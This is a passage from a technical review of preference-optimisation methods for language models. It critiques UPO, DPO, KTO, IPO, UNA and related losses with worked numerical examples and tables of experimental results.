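The value loss trains only the value head, because the code stops its gradient from reaching the language model. The likelihood term stays off for the first 100 steps so that the value head can settle, although this makes little difference according to a comment in the code. Training takes one pass over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at ten times that rate for KTO, but used the lower rate in most of their comparisons so that every method had the same setting.

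All this adds about ten lines of code and, by Badrinath and colleagues' timings, at most 0.4% to the training time. KTO needs a reference policy for its implicit rewards, so only the likelihood term works without a reference model. Badrinath and colleagues nevertheless list the absence of a reference model among the method's advantages.

### How much the reward changes the training

The auxiliary reward in the main experiments is 0.95 times a safety score plus 0.05 times a readability score. The safety score is one minus the highest of the classifier's six harm probabilities. The readability score is 1 for text at or below a fourth-grade level and falls steadily to 0 at ninth grade. Badrinath and colleagues chose the two weights by intuition, without tuning.

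Suppose the expected reward is 0.95, which is plausible if more than 95% of the responses in the data are safe. Take two responses at a grade level of 6.5, which gives each a readability score of 0.5. One is entirely safe, and the classifier gives the other a toxicity of 0.9.

| Response | Auxiliary reward | Advantage | Weight, advantage × 0.5 | Weight, advantage × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.975 | 0.025 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
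| Toxicity 0.9 | 0.120 | −0.830 | 0.66 | 0.016 |

The table has two columns of weights because the paper is inconsistent. Its code multiplies the advantage by the temperature, which is 0.5. Another passage gives α/β as 5, which equals 0.5 divided by KTO's default β of 0.1. The code is better evidence of what ran, so the weights were probably 1.01 and 0.66.

With those weights, the likelihood term pushes up the likelihood of the toxic response about two thirds as hard as that of the safe one. Badrinath and colleagues write that the term can upweight or downweight rejected responses "arbitrarily", but the weights are exponentials and so never negative, which means that downweighting a response can only reduce the upward push.

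The toxic response can still lose probability, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. If unsafe responses of this kind make up 5% of the data, a policy trained on the likelihood term alone would produce them 3.3% of the time, or 0.07% with the larger multiplier. Raising γ makes the policy follow this term more closely but does not change the 3.3%. Only a higher temperature (the multiplier) lowers that figure, and reaching 1% would take a multiplier of about 1.9, nearly four times the one in the code.

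The readability score matters even less. The weight changes by a factor of only exp(0.5 × 0.05) = 1.025 between the simplest possible response and the hardest. That 2.5% difference can hardly explain why UPO's models wrote much more simply than KTO's. UPO's models averaged a grade level of 7.5, almost the same as the 7.6 before preference training, so the term seems mainly to have kept KTO from making the language harder. Fine-tuning on the same responses without any reward might have done the same. GPT-4 also rated UPO's answers about as highly when random numbers replaced the auxiliary reward, but that test did not measure safety or readability, so it shows only that overall quality does not depend on the reward.

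The preference loss can also outweigh the likelihood term. At the start of training, KTO pushes the log-probability of each response up or down with a strength of β/4, or 0.025 at its default β. The likelihood term contributes 0.5 times the weight divided by the length. If annotators chose a toxic response over a safe one and both are 100 tokens long, KTO pushes the toxic response up and the safe one down with a strength of 0.025, while the likelihood term contributes only 0.005 times the weight.

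| Response | Push from KTO | Push from the likelihood term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, toxic | +0.0250 | +0.0033 | +0.0283 |
| Rejected, safe | −0.0250 | +0.0051 | −0.0199 |

So UPO starts by making the toxic response more likely and the safe one less likely, and the larger multiplier would not change either direction. Badrinath and colleagues criticise MODPO for raising the chosen response's likelihood even when the designer's score strongly favours the other, but UPO starts the same way on a single conflicting pair. UPO differs from MODPO later in training, because KTO's effect weakens as a response's implicit reward moves away from the reference point, while the likelihood term keeps its strength. For the safe response, the two balance when the implicit reward is about 2.9 below the reference point, and the likelihood term then stops the response from becoming less likely. If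 the reference point is near zero, each of the response's 100 tokens is by then about a quarter less likely on average.

A designer could directly lower the probability of toxic text by using the advantage itself as the weight, which would be −0.83 for the toxic response and 0.025 for the safe one. But a log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by making the same bad responses ever less likely, degrading everything else the model has learned. Exponential weights avoid this problem because they are always positive, but this also means they cannot directly make a response less likely.

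### Comparison with a plain fine-tuning loss

If the weights are nearly equal, UPO's extra term is close to supervised fine-tuning on every response in the dataset, chosen and rejected alike. Other researchers add a plain fine-tuning loss to DPO, usually on the chosen responses only:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_w|x)\big]$$

*From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025), which trains models on judgements of their reasoning, adds the fine-tuning term to stabilise training. *3D-Properties* (2024) explains how this might work. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, and training can improve that ratio by making the rejected response very unlikely. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient on the chosen response vanishes too, even if the chosen response is still improbable. The fine-tuning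 loss's gradient does not vanish, so the chosen response keeps becoming more likely.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called premature satisfaction. Suppose β is 1, the reference policy's log-probability for the chosen response is 3 lower than for the rejected one, and training has narrowed the policy's gap to 1. DPO's weight on the pair has dropped to 0.119, although the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the penalised objective is designed to keep the policy near its reference. But if the labels are right and the reference policy is wrong, a term that raises the chosen response's own probability is useful. Yuan and colleagues instead change the DPO loss so that it treats the reference policy as neutral on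 such pairs.

A more formal justification comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Overoptimisation happens when a policy exploits errors in a reward that was learned from limited data. To guard against it, they look for the policy that does best, relative to some baseline policy, under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels reasonably well. They show that, under certain regularity conditions, this amounts to choosing the reward function that minimises

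$$\mathcal{L}_D(r)+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\,r(x,y)\Big]$$

The term L_D measures how badly the reward function fits the labels, and β log Z_r is the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach under that reward. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward can be written in terms of its best policy as r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z_r. The two β log Z_r terms then cancel, and apart from a constant the bracket becomes the average of −β log π(y|x) over the baseline's responses. The result is the DPO loss plus ηβ times a fine-tuning loss.

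Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall in human reward, compared with any policy that the data cover well, shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. The baseline policy in their fine-tuning loss can be any policy that the data cover, and they use the chosen responses. UPO with DPO as its preference loss has the same form, apart from the division by length, and its baseline is the reweighted dataset. Their argument therefore gives some support for using the extra term to protect against overoptimisation, but none for using it to pursue the designer's goal, because the guarantee concerns only the reward behind the users' preferences. In the theorem, η and β each shrink as 1/√N, so the weight on the fine-tuning loss shrinks as 1/N, and a designer who followed the theorem would lose influence as the dataset grew.

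Liu and colleagues give an example in which it matters whether the term includes rejected responses. There are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the only label marks A as better than B. The reference policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.45 each and C 0.1. The last row below shows the result of adding a loss like UPO's, with β = 1, a weight of 0.5 and equal auxiliary rewards.

| Loss | A | B | C |
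|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one of many equally good solutions | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on A and B | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 |

DPO only requires B's probability to fall to zero. A and C can share the rest in any proportion, so C, which nobody evaluated, can end up with half the probability. Either fine-tuning loss removes C, but fine-tuning on both responses also keeps some of B, which annotators rejected. Keeping some of B would be worth accepting if B were better for the designer's goal, but it has no benefit when the auxiliary rewards are equal.

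### Does the combined loss reach the joint optimum?

Badrinath and colleagues prove that π\*, the joint optimum, solves their combined objective. The proof assumes that the preference loss equals the average preference reward, up to a constant factor, and that the added term is the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_r\*). The theorem is correct under these assumptions, because the average of r_p minus β KL(π‖π_r\*) equals the joint objective, apart from a constant.

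But the algorithm satisfies neither assumption. A loss that equalled the average preference reward would put all the probability on the users' favourite response. DPO instead gives (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) in the toy example because its solution already includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Since π_r\* is also tied to the reference policy, pulling the policy towards it as well counts that penalty twice.

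If double counting were the only problem, halving β would restore the joint optimum. Suppose the preference part were the full penalised RLHF objective and the added term were the reverse divergence with weight β. The solution would be the reference policy times exp((r_p + αA)/(2β)), which balances the goals correctly but has only half the intended strength. In the example, this solution is (0.307, 0.186, 0.506).

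DPO's loss shares its optimum with the penalised objective but has a different shape everywhere else. That starts to matter once another term pulls the policy away from DPO's optimum, and the forward divergence adds a further mismatch. Response B shows that no choice of γ can repair this. At the joint optimum B has a probability of 0.090, and the pushes on it are as follows:

- The likelihood term pushes B up, because its target for B is 0.107.
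- DPO's pairs of A and B exert no push, because the implicit reward gap between them is exactly 1, as the labels require.
- DPO's pairs of B and C push B up. Annotators choose B in half of these comparisons, but the policy's implicit rewards differ by 2 in C's favour and predict that B wins only 11.9% of them.

Nothing pushes B's probability down, so the joint optimum is not a stationary point for any positive γ, however often each pair occurs in the data. The joint solution multiplies two factors, both of which are small for B because it is poor on both goals. Minimising the sum of two losses instead gives a compromise between a policy that gives B a probability of 0.212 and one that gives it 0.107.

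The next table shows where training would converge if the three pairs were equally common and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The last column is the value of the joint objective, with αR as the auxiliary reward.

| Training | A | B | C | Joint objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.877 |
| DPO + likelihood term, γ = 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.455 | 1.208 |
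| DPO + likelihood term, γ = 2 | 0.209 | 0.139 | 0.652 | 1.295 |
| DPO + likelihood term, γ = 5 | 0.155 | 0.119 | 0.726 | 1.283 |
| Likelihood term alone | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 1.247 |
| Joint optimum | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 1.309 |

So the theorem does not describe the algorithm, but in this example the mismatch does little harm. With γ = 2, combined training comes within 0.014 of the best possible value, closer than either term alone. The resulting policy gives C the right probability and B too much. However, a designer would have to find that γ by trial, and an example with three responses and exact labels is much easier than real data.

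The theorem would still fail with MODPO's margin-shifted loss as the preference part. The joint optimum already minimizes that loss, so adding the likelihood term could only move the policy away from the optimum.

The theory is weaker still for KTO, which the main experiments use. Badrinath and colleagues argue that KTO has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. Their proof undoes the logistic function on each example before taking the average, but a policy that maximises the average of the transformed values need not maximise the average of the originals. A theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues implies that KTO and DPO can have different optimal policies. Suppose 73.1% of annotators prefer A to B and β is 1. If the reference policy makes B more than 2.7 times as likely as A, the optimal DPO policy still produces B more often than A. KTO, with equal weights on good and bad responses, keeps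 raising the probability of A relative to B. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage of KTO because it favours the response that most annotators prefer.

The likelihood term also seems to give KTO a stopping point that it otherwise lacks. With a fixed reference point, KTO's loss on such labels keeps falling as B becomes less likely, and its gradient shrinks but never reverses. The likelihood term pushes the probability of a response in the dataset back up when it gets too low. This may be why UPO's answers on a 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed about as long as the chosen responses, while the median answer from KTO alone was more than five times as long.

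UPO therefore achieves less than its derivation implies, but it is still useful. It accepts any score that a program can compute, doesn't need responses labelled as winners and losers on the designer's goal, and shifts the model in the intended direction with almost no extra computation. The size of the shift depends on the temperature and the contents of the dataset. The term can only give existing responses more or less weight. For the profanity request, where the chosen response was a rant, it would raise the rant's probability along with the rest.

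## Fitting the model to reward scores with one general loss

UPO keeps the preference loss and adds a second term for the designer's score. A developer can instead combine all the goals into one score and train the policy until its implicit rewards agree with that score.

In the toy example, the combined score (the preference reward plus the weighted auxiliary reward) is 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. A policy whose implicit rewards differ by the same amounts gives the three responses probabilities of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. This is the joint optimum, which DPO with UPO's extra term could not reach at any weight. But this approach needs numerical scores for both the users' preferences and the designer's goal, whereas UPO needs only labels for the users' preferences.

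### Matching reward differences

NVIDIA introduced reward-aware preference optimisation in 2024 to train its Nemotron-4 340B model, and Sun and colleagues later generalised it. Write s for the explicit score, which can come from a reward model or any other program. For two responses to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\hat r_1-\hat r_2\,\big\|\,\eta\,(s_1-s_2)\big)\Big]$$

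D is a distance that is zero when its two arguments are equal, and η sets the scale of the explicit score. The loss compares differences so that the unknown β log Z(x) cancels, as in DPO. A policy that matches every difference is proportional to π_ref exp(ηs/β), so doubling η gives the same optimum as halving β.

Sun and colleagues use two distances. One is half the squared difference, ½(a − b)². The other converts each gap into a probability of winning with the logistic function, then takes the KL divergence between the two probabilities:

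$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a\,\|\,b)=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

The squared distance pushes the implicit gap a towards the explicit gap b with strength b − a, and the KL distance with strength σ(b) − σ(a). At the start of training, a is 0. If b is 1, the strength is 1 under the squared distance and 0.231 under the KL distance. If b is 10, the strengths are 10 and 0.5, so one extreme score has much less influence under the KL distance.

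DPO also gets a net push of 0.231 when 73.1% of the labels on a pair favour A. A single pair with an explicit gap of 1 gives as much information as an unlimited number of such labels. Explicit gaps remove the problem that MODPO has with single labels. When users prefer A by 1 and the designer's score favours B by 5, the explicit gap is −4, and the loss pushes towards it from the first step.

### DPO, IPO and REINFORCE as special cases

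If the explicit gap is infinite, σ(b) is 1 and the second term of the KL distance vanishes, leaving the DPO loss, −log σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂). DPO in effect treats the chosen response in every labeled pair as infinitely better than the rejected one. Other choices give other known methods.

| Distance | Explicit gap | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Infinite | DPO |
| KL | log(c/(1 − c)), the same for every pair | DPO with labels assumed correct with probability c |
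| Squared | ½ for every pair | Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) |
| Squared | Difference between the reward model's scores | Distilled DPO |
| Squared, leave-one-out, on fresh responses | Difference between the reward model's scores | Leave-one-out REINFORCE |

Sun and colleagues also list SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Its match to their general loss is doubtful. To get it, they remove SimPO's margin and choose a "reference" whose log-probability is proportional to length, though they note that this is not a valid probability distribution. Even then, their formula subtracts a multiple of the length, whereas SimPO divides by the length.

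The last row of the table connects a regression loss with reinforcement learning, and two responses are enough to derive it. Let the current policy generate y₁ and y₂, set η to 1, and define the penalised reward of each response as

$$u_k=s_k-\hat r_k=s_k-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k|x)}$$

The leave-one-out distance first subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses. With only two responses, that average is simply the other response's reward, so

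$$D=\tfrac12\big[(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)-(s_1-s_2)\big]^2+\tfrac12\big[(\hat r_2-\hat r_1)-(s_2-s_1)\big]^2=(u_1-u_2)^2$$

Treat the two responses as fixed data and differentiate. The scores do not depend on the policy, so the gradient of u_k is −β∇log π(y_k|x), and gradient descent moves in the direction

$$-\nabla D=2\beta\,(u_1-u_2)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2|x)\big)$$

Leave-one-out REINFORCE gives y₁ an advantage of u₁ − u₂ and y₂ an advantage of u₂ − u₁. It multiplies each advantage by the gradient of that response's log-probability and averages the two results:

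$$\tfrac12\,(u_1-u_2)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2|x)\big)$$

The two directions are identical, and the factor of 4β between them only changes the step size. Sun and colleagues prove the same for any number of responses. If A and B have scores of 1 and 0 and β is 1, the first step raises A and lowers B. Once the implicit gap reaches 1, the two penalised rewards are equal and the pair no longer changes the model. DPO's updates, in contrast, cancel only on average over many labels.

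The equivalence holds only for freshly sampled responses. On a fixed dataset, the same formula still fits the gaps but no longer estimates the gradient of the penalised objective.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the framework works on whole responses and does not recover PPO. A response's implicit reward is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios times β, and the loss constrains only the sum. If a 100-token answer contains one false name, every token's log-probability gets the same coefficient, including those in the correct sentences. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, so it can in principle put most of the penalty on the name. Sun and colleagues leave a token-level version to future work.

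### Older general forms

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, had already proposed a general objective, ΨPO, and derived IPO from it. It has no reward in it:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'|x)\big)\Big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here μ is the policy that produced the dataset, τ corresponds to β, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the probability q that people prefer y to y′. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ(q) is the reward of y minus the reward of y′. The objective is then the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same solution.

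Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to log-odds because they have no upper limit. Raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and a unanimous preference counts as an infinite reward. The optimal policy then never produces the losing response, however large τ is. Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this affects RLHF less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

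IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, so the policy tries to maximise its chance of beating a response from the dataset. Take two responses that are equally common under both μ and the reference policy, and suppose everyone prefers the first. Against a random draw from μ, the first response wins three quarters of the time (a draw against itself counts as half a win) and the second wins one quarter. The difference is ½, which explains the fixed gap in the table. IPO's loss for one labelled pair is, up to a constant factor,

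$$\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

In this example, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, while under DPO the probability goes to 100% at any τ.

This protection changes the goal of training as well as the loss. With labels that split 73.1% to 26.9%, IPO's targets of +½ and −½ average to an implicit gap of 0.231, while DPO recovers the Bradley-Terry gap of 1. A developer who trusts the Bradley-Terry model would consider IPO's gap too small. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses, so their experiments illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence about language models.

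*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generalises the loss instead of the goal. It treats preference learning as binary classification and minimises the average of f(r̂_w − r̂_l), where f can be any convex function that slopes downwards at zero. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss from support vector machines gives SLiC (2023). Their squared loss sets the target at 1, so β must be twice as large as IPO's to give the same result. Losses not previously used for preferences, such as the exponential loss from boosting, give new methods. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimising any of these losses is also the best policy, under the usual KL penalty, for the reward function that minimises the same loss.

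The shape of f determines how firmly training holds the policy near its reference. On a pair with a unanimous label, the logistic loss widens the gap forever, the hinge loss stops once the gap reaches 1, and the squared loss pulls the gap back if it overshoots. Tang and colleagues found that the variants gave similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference policy, but at different values of β. Reward-aware preference optimisation extends their formula, which uses the same target for every pair, by letting the target vary with the score.

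In their January 2026 review, Raheja and Pochhi mix up the two general forms. They credit Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues with a ΨPO in which Ψ is a convex function of the implicit reward gap, but that is the form Tang and colleagues use. In the original ΨPO, Ψ acts on preference probabilities and defines what the policy should maximise, before a training loss is chosen. For DPO, Ψ is therefore the log-odds in the original and −log σ in the review. Raheja and Pochhi also present KTO as a special case of their formula, but KTO's loss takes single responses, which have no reward gap.

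### Scoring one response at a time

Reward differences require at least two responses per prompt, and much feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating, comes with only one. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, propose a method called unified alignment (UNA) that fits each response's implicit reward directly to its own score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UNA}}=\mathbb{E}\big[g\big(s(x,y),\,\hat r(x,y)\big)\big]$$

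The function g measures the mismatch, and it varies with the feedback:

- For pairs, UNA uses the DPO loss, so the two methods are the same.
- For binary feedback, good responses get a score of 1 and bad ones 0. UNA passes the implicit reward through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, then applies cross-entropy or squared error.
- For scalar ratings, UNA rescales the scores, usually to between 0 and 1, and applies squared error.

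UNA's loss leaves out the term β log Z(x), which is part of DPO's exact relation between reward and policy. Wang and colleagues claim to prove that the optimal policy satisfies r = β log(π/π_ref) with no further term. Their proof shows that the optimal π equals π_ref exp(r/β) divided by some constant λ, and then sets λ to 1 as a special case. But λ can't be chosen freely, because it must equal Z(x) for the probabilities to sum to one.

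Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with β = 1 and scores of 1 and 0.5. To match both scores, the policy would need probabilities of ½e ≈ 1.36 and ½e^0.5 ≈ 0.82, which add up to 2.18 instead of 1. The first score can't be matched even on its own, because a response with a reference probability of ½ can have an implicit reward of at most log 2 ≈ 0.69. Minimizing squared error therefore gives a compromise, which depends on a constant that should make no difference.

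| Fitting method | Probability of the better response | Implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution, or matching the difference of 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.219 and −0.281 |
| Squared error, targets 1 and 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.132 and −0.153 |
| Squared error, targets 2 and 1.5 | 0.545 | 0.087 and −0.095 |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They describe UNA's implicit reward as the special case of DPO's in which Z(x) equals 1, and a more general derivation in their appendix restores a term for each prompt, equal to β log Z(x). The training loss does not include that term. They rescale the scores to put explicit and implicit rewards on a common scale, but one rescaling for the whole dataset can't make Z(x) equal 1 for every prompt. Passing the implicit reward through the logistic function doesn't help in the example either, because a target of 1 would then require an infinite implicit reward.

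With real text, the few rated responses to a prompt make up a tiny share of everything the model could write, so the policy can usually meet all their targets by taking probability from unrated responses. A response with a score of 0 then keeps its reference probability, and any response with a positive score becomes more likely. If the ratings run from 0 to 1 and the loss compares them directly with the implicit reward, the target for even the worst rating leaves a response as likely as before. The position of zero on the rating scale therefore determines how rated responses are treated relative to all the unrated ones, a comparison the annotators never made.

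The omission is much less harmful when the policy generates the responses itself. For squared error, each response then contributes a step proportional to

$$\big(s(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$$

The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the average step. In the two-response example, training on fresh samples ends at the correct 0.622. With squared error on the raw scores, online UNA has the same average step as plain REINFORCE on the penalised reward, although Wang and colleagues present it as supervised learning that replaces reinforcement learning. Online UNA lacks a baseline, such as the leave-one-out average, which would reduce the noise in each step.

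*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the constant and still scores responses singly on fixed data. Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed among the reference policy's responses, so the method replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of those responses that score no higher. If there are few ties, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. At β = 1, log Z is 0.541, and the regression target for a median response is 0.5 − 0.541 = −0.041. The developer has to estimate each quantile by comparing the response with samples from the reference policy, and the transformation discards the original distances between rewards.

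### What the UNA experiments found

Wang and colleagues trained four models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on several qualities. They combined the ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence into one score. Each cell below gives the TruthfulQA result, then the IFEval result. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions that a program can check.

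| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 / 23.2 | 45.2 / 13.2 | 52.2 / 42.3 | 39.7 / 27.5 |
| DPO | 44.8 / 26.3 | 53.5 / 19.6 | 51.8 / 40.2 | 40.4 / 28.3 |
| KTO | 47.7 / 24.2 | 55.1 / 23.2 | 52.1 / 43.2 | 39.7 / 27.7 |
| UNA, binary | 48.3 / 26.5 | 54.8 / 23.0 | 52.1 / 39.6 | 40.8 / 26.2 |
| UNA, scalar | 55.1 / 37.3 | 60.5 / 35.1 | 64.4 / 53.5 | 45.7 / 29.8 |

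The gains from scalar scores look large, but those runs also used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, six times the rate for every other method. Wang and colleagues say they searched for the best settings, which may justify the difference. Still, DPO and KTO left Qwen and Gemma almost where they started, which suggests that their learning rate was too low. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the higher learning rate.

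At the same learning rate, UNA's advantage is much less clear. Binary UNA beat KTO on all seven benchmarks with Mistral, but KTO scored higher on five of the seven with Llama and on five with Qwen. Scalar UNA did not improve every score, and Llama's fell from 5.7 to 5.0 on difficult mathematics problems.

Wang and colleagues also compared online UNA with PPO, using the same prompts and reward model. UNA scored higher on most tests, though never by more than 2.5 points on the seven benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers, the Mistral model won 10.3% of comparisons before training, 10.2% after PPO and 10.5% after UNA. Since PPO did not improve on the starting model there, outscoring it is weak evidence for UNA. The time saving is more convincing, as 20,000 steps on eight GPUs took about 6.5 hours with UNA and 8 hours with PPO.

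### Adding demonstrations to the same loss

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *UFT*, extend UNA to supervised fine-tuning. Their method, unified fine-tuning (UFT), gives each demonstration (an example answer for the policy to imitate) the top score of 1 and mixes the demonstrations with the rated responses in a single training stage. For a demonstration, one version of the loss is

$$\big(\sigma(\hat r)-1\big)^2$$

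Only an infinite implicit reward would bring this to zero, so the loss always pushes the answer's probability up, as ordinary fine-tuning does. Wang and colleagues say that a KL term keeps the model near its starting point, but the formula contains no separate KL penalty. The only restraint is that the push weakens as the implicit reward grows. This restraint is probably slight, because at their β of 0.01 an answer has to become e^100 times as likely before its implicit reward rises by 1.

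The experiments favour the single stage. Mistral 7B scored 46.0 on IFEval after UFT on 20,000 rated examples and 20,000 demonstrations from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. Fine-tuning followed by DPO, KTO or UNA gave at most 26.8, less than the 29.5 from fine-tuning alone. But in earlier experiments, UNA had reached 37.3 with the same base model and ratings and no fine-tuning stage, so the two-stage runs may have been poorly tuned. The advantage of UFT was smaller for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 64.1 against 57.3. The mix of data also affected results. Mistral's TruthfulQA score fell from 56.7 to 50.2 when Wang and colleagues raised the number of UltraChat demonstrations from 16,000 to 260,000 and kept the rated data fixed.

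### When to fit a score and when to add a term

Fitting a score makes most sense when a developer has reliable scores for users' preferences, such as detailed human ratings or the output of a strong reward model. The designer's score can then be added to these, and the model can be trained directly towards the joint optimum. This also handles conflicts between the two better than UPO does. If annotators chose a toxic response over a safe one but the safe one has the higher total score, difference matching lowers the toxic response's probability relative to the safe one's from the first step, while UPO at first raises it.

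However, the policy also learns the score's mistakes. A reward model trained on the same preference pairs adds no new human judgement, and when Sun and colleagues used such a model to score fresh responses, training barely improved on the starting policy. When scores are combined, their ranges also matter. If a designer adds a toxicity score between 0 and 1 to a preference reward that ranges over 20 points, toxicity has almost no effect on the total.

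An added term like UPO's is the better choice when users' preferences exist only as labels and the designer has a modest goal that a program can compute, such as keeping the language simple. It needs no reward model, and with KTO as the preference loss it also works when each prompt has only one response. Difference matching can't use single-response data. UNA can, but on a fixed dataset its targets need a correction for each prompt, such as the one that quantiles provide, to describe the policy that maximises the penalised objective.

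## Checking whether the direct loss finds the reinforcement learning solution

UPO, MODPO and difference matching all start from the exact solution of the penalised objective, which assumes the policy can give any probability to any response. Real language models have a fixed number of parameters, and developers often train only some of them. If the policy can't represent the exact solution, DPO and RLHF may arrive at different approximations of it. Limited labels can make the resulting policies differ further.

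### Four cases with unlimited labels

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO and RLHF by how well their policies score on the penalised objective under the true preference reward. They first assume unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, so error can come only from limits on what each network can represent. A network's model class is the set of functions it can produce by varying its trainable parameters. The reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward, and the policy class is adequate if it contains the exact solution.

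| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Both methods reach the exact solution |
| Adequate | Too weak | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO can do worse |
| Too weak | Adequate | DPO reaches the exact solution, and RLHF can do worse |
| Too weak | Too weak | Either method can win |

With a weak policy class, the methods differ because RLHF maximises the penalised reward, while DPO fits the policy's implicit reward gaps to the labels. A good fit to the labels doesn't guarantee a high reward. Labelling fresh pairs from the current policy doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues give an example in which this online form of DPO ends at the same inferior policy as offline DPO.

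With a weak reward class, RLHF loses information in its first stage that it cannot recover in the second. DPO skips the first stage, so it can still fit the labels exactly.

When both classes are too weak, the two methods get the same result if the reward model can express exactly the same reward gaps as the policy's implicit reward, because they fit the same set of functions to the same labels. RLHF's second stage then only finds the policy that matches the fitted reward. In all other cases, the outcome depends on the task, even when one class contains the other.

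### Why the policy has the harder job

Shi and colleagues argue that, for language models, the policy class is more likely to be inadequate than the reward class. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy generates one token at a time, and each choice has to account for how the rest of the response will probably turn out.

Suppose a response has two tokens and the reward is 1 if the second token is polite and 0 otherwise. The reference policy picks one of two first tokens with equal probability. The second token is polite 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. With β = 1, the exact solution multiplies each first token's probability by the average of exp(reward) over its possible continuations, which is 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55 for one and 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17 for the other. The probabilities move from 0.5 each to 0.685 and 0.315, although the reward does not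 depend on the first token. The reward model only has to recognise politeness, while the policy also has to learn which first tokens tend to lead to it.

This difference affects how many labels each method needs. Shi and colleagues study a two-token task in which a linear reward has d features for the first token but only k of them matter. They measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward gap between the two responses of a pair. With n labels, and apart from constants and minor factors:

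- Reward learning can reduce the error to k log d / n if it considers only reward functions with at most k non-zero weights.
- A faster method, which penalises the total size of the weights, has a guarantee of √(k log d / n).
- DPO's error cannot fall below about d / n once n is at least of order d², whichever estimator it uses.

DPO does worse because the policy it has to learn depends on the reference policy as well as the reward, so many features are relevant to that policy even when only a few are relevant to the reward.

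With d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million labels, the three expressions are 0.00007 for the first method, 0.0083 for the faster method and 0.001 for DPO. The first is about 14 times smaller than DPO's, but the second is larger. The second would not be smaller with other values either, because DPO's lower limit applies only when n is at least of order d², and from that point on the faster method's guarantee is no better than d / n. Ordinary reward models use neither method. The faster one may do better in practice than its guarantee, but only the first has a proven advantage, and it is generally impractical because it has to search over sets of features.

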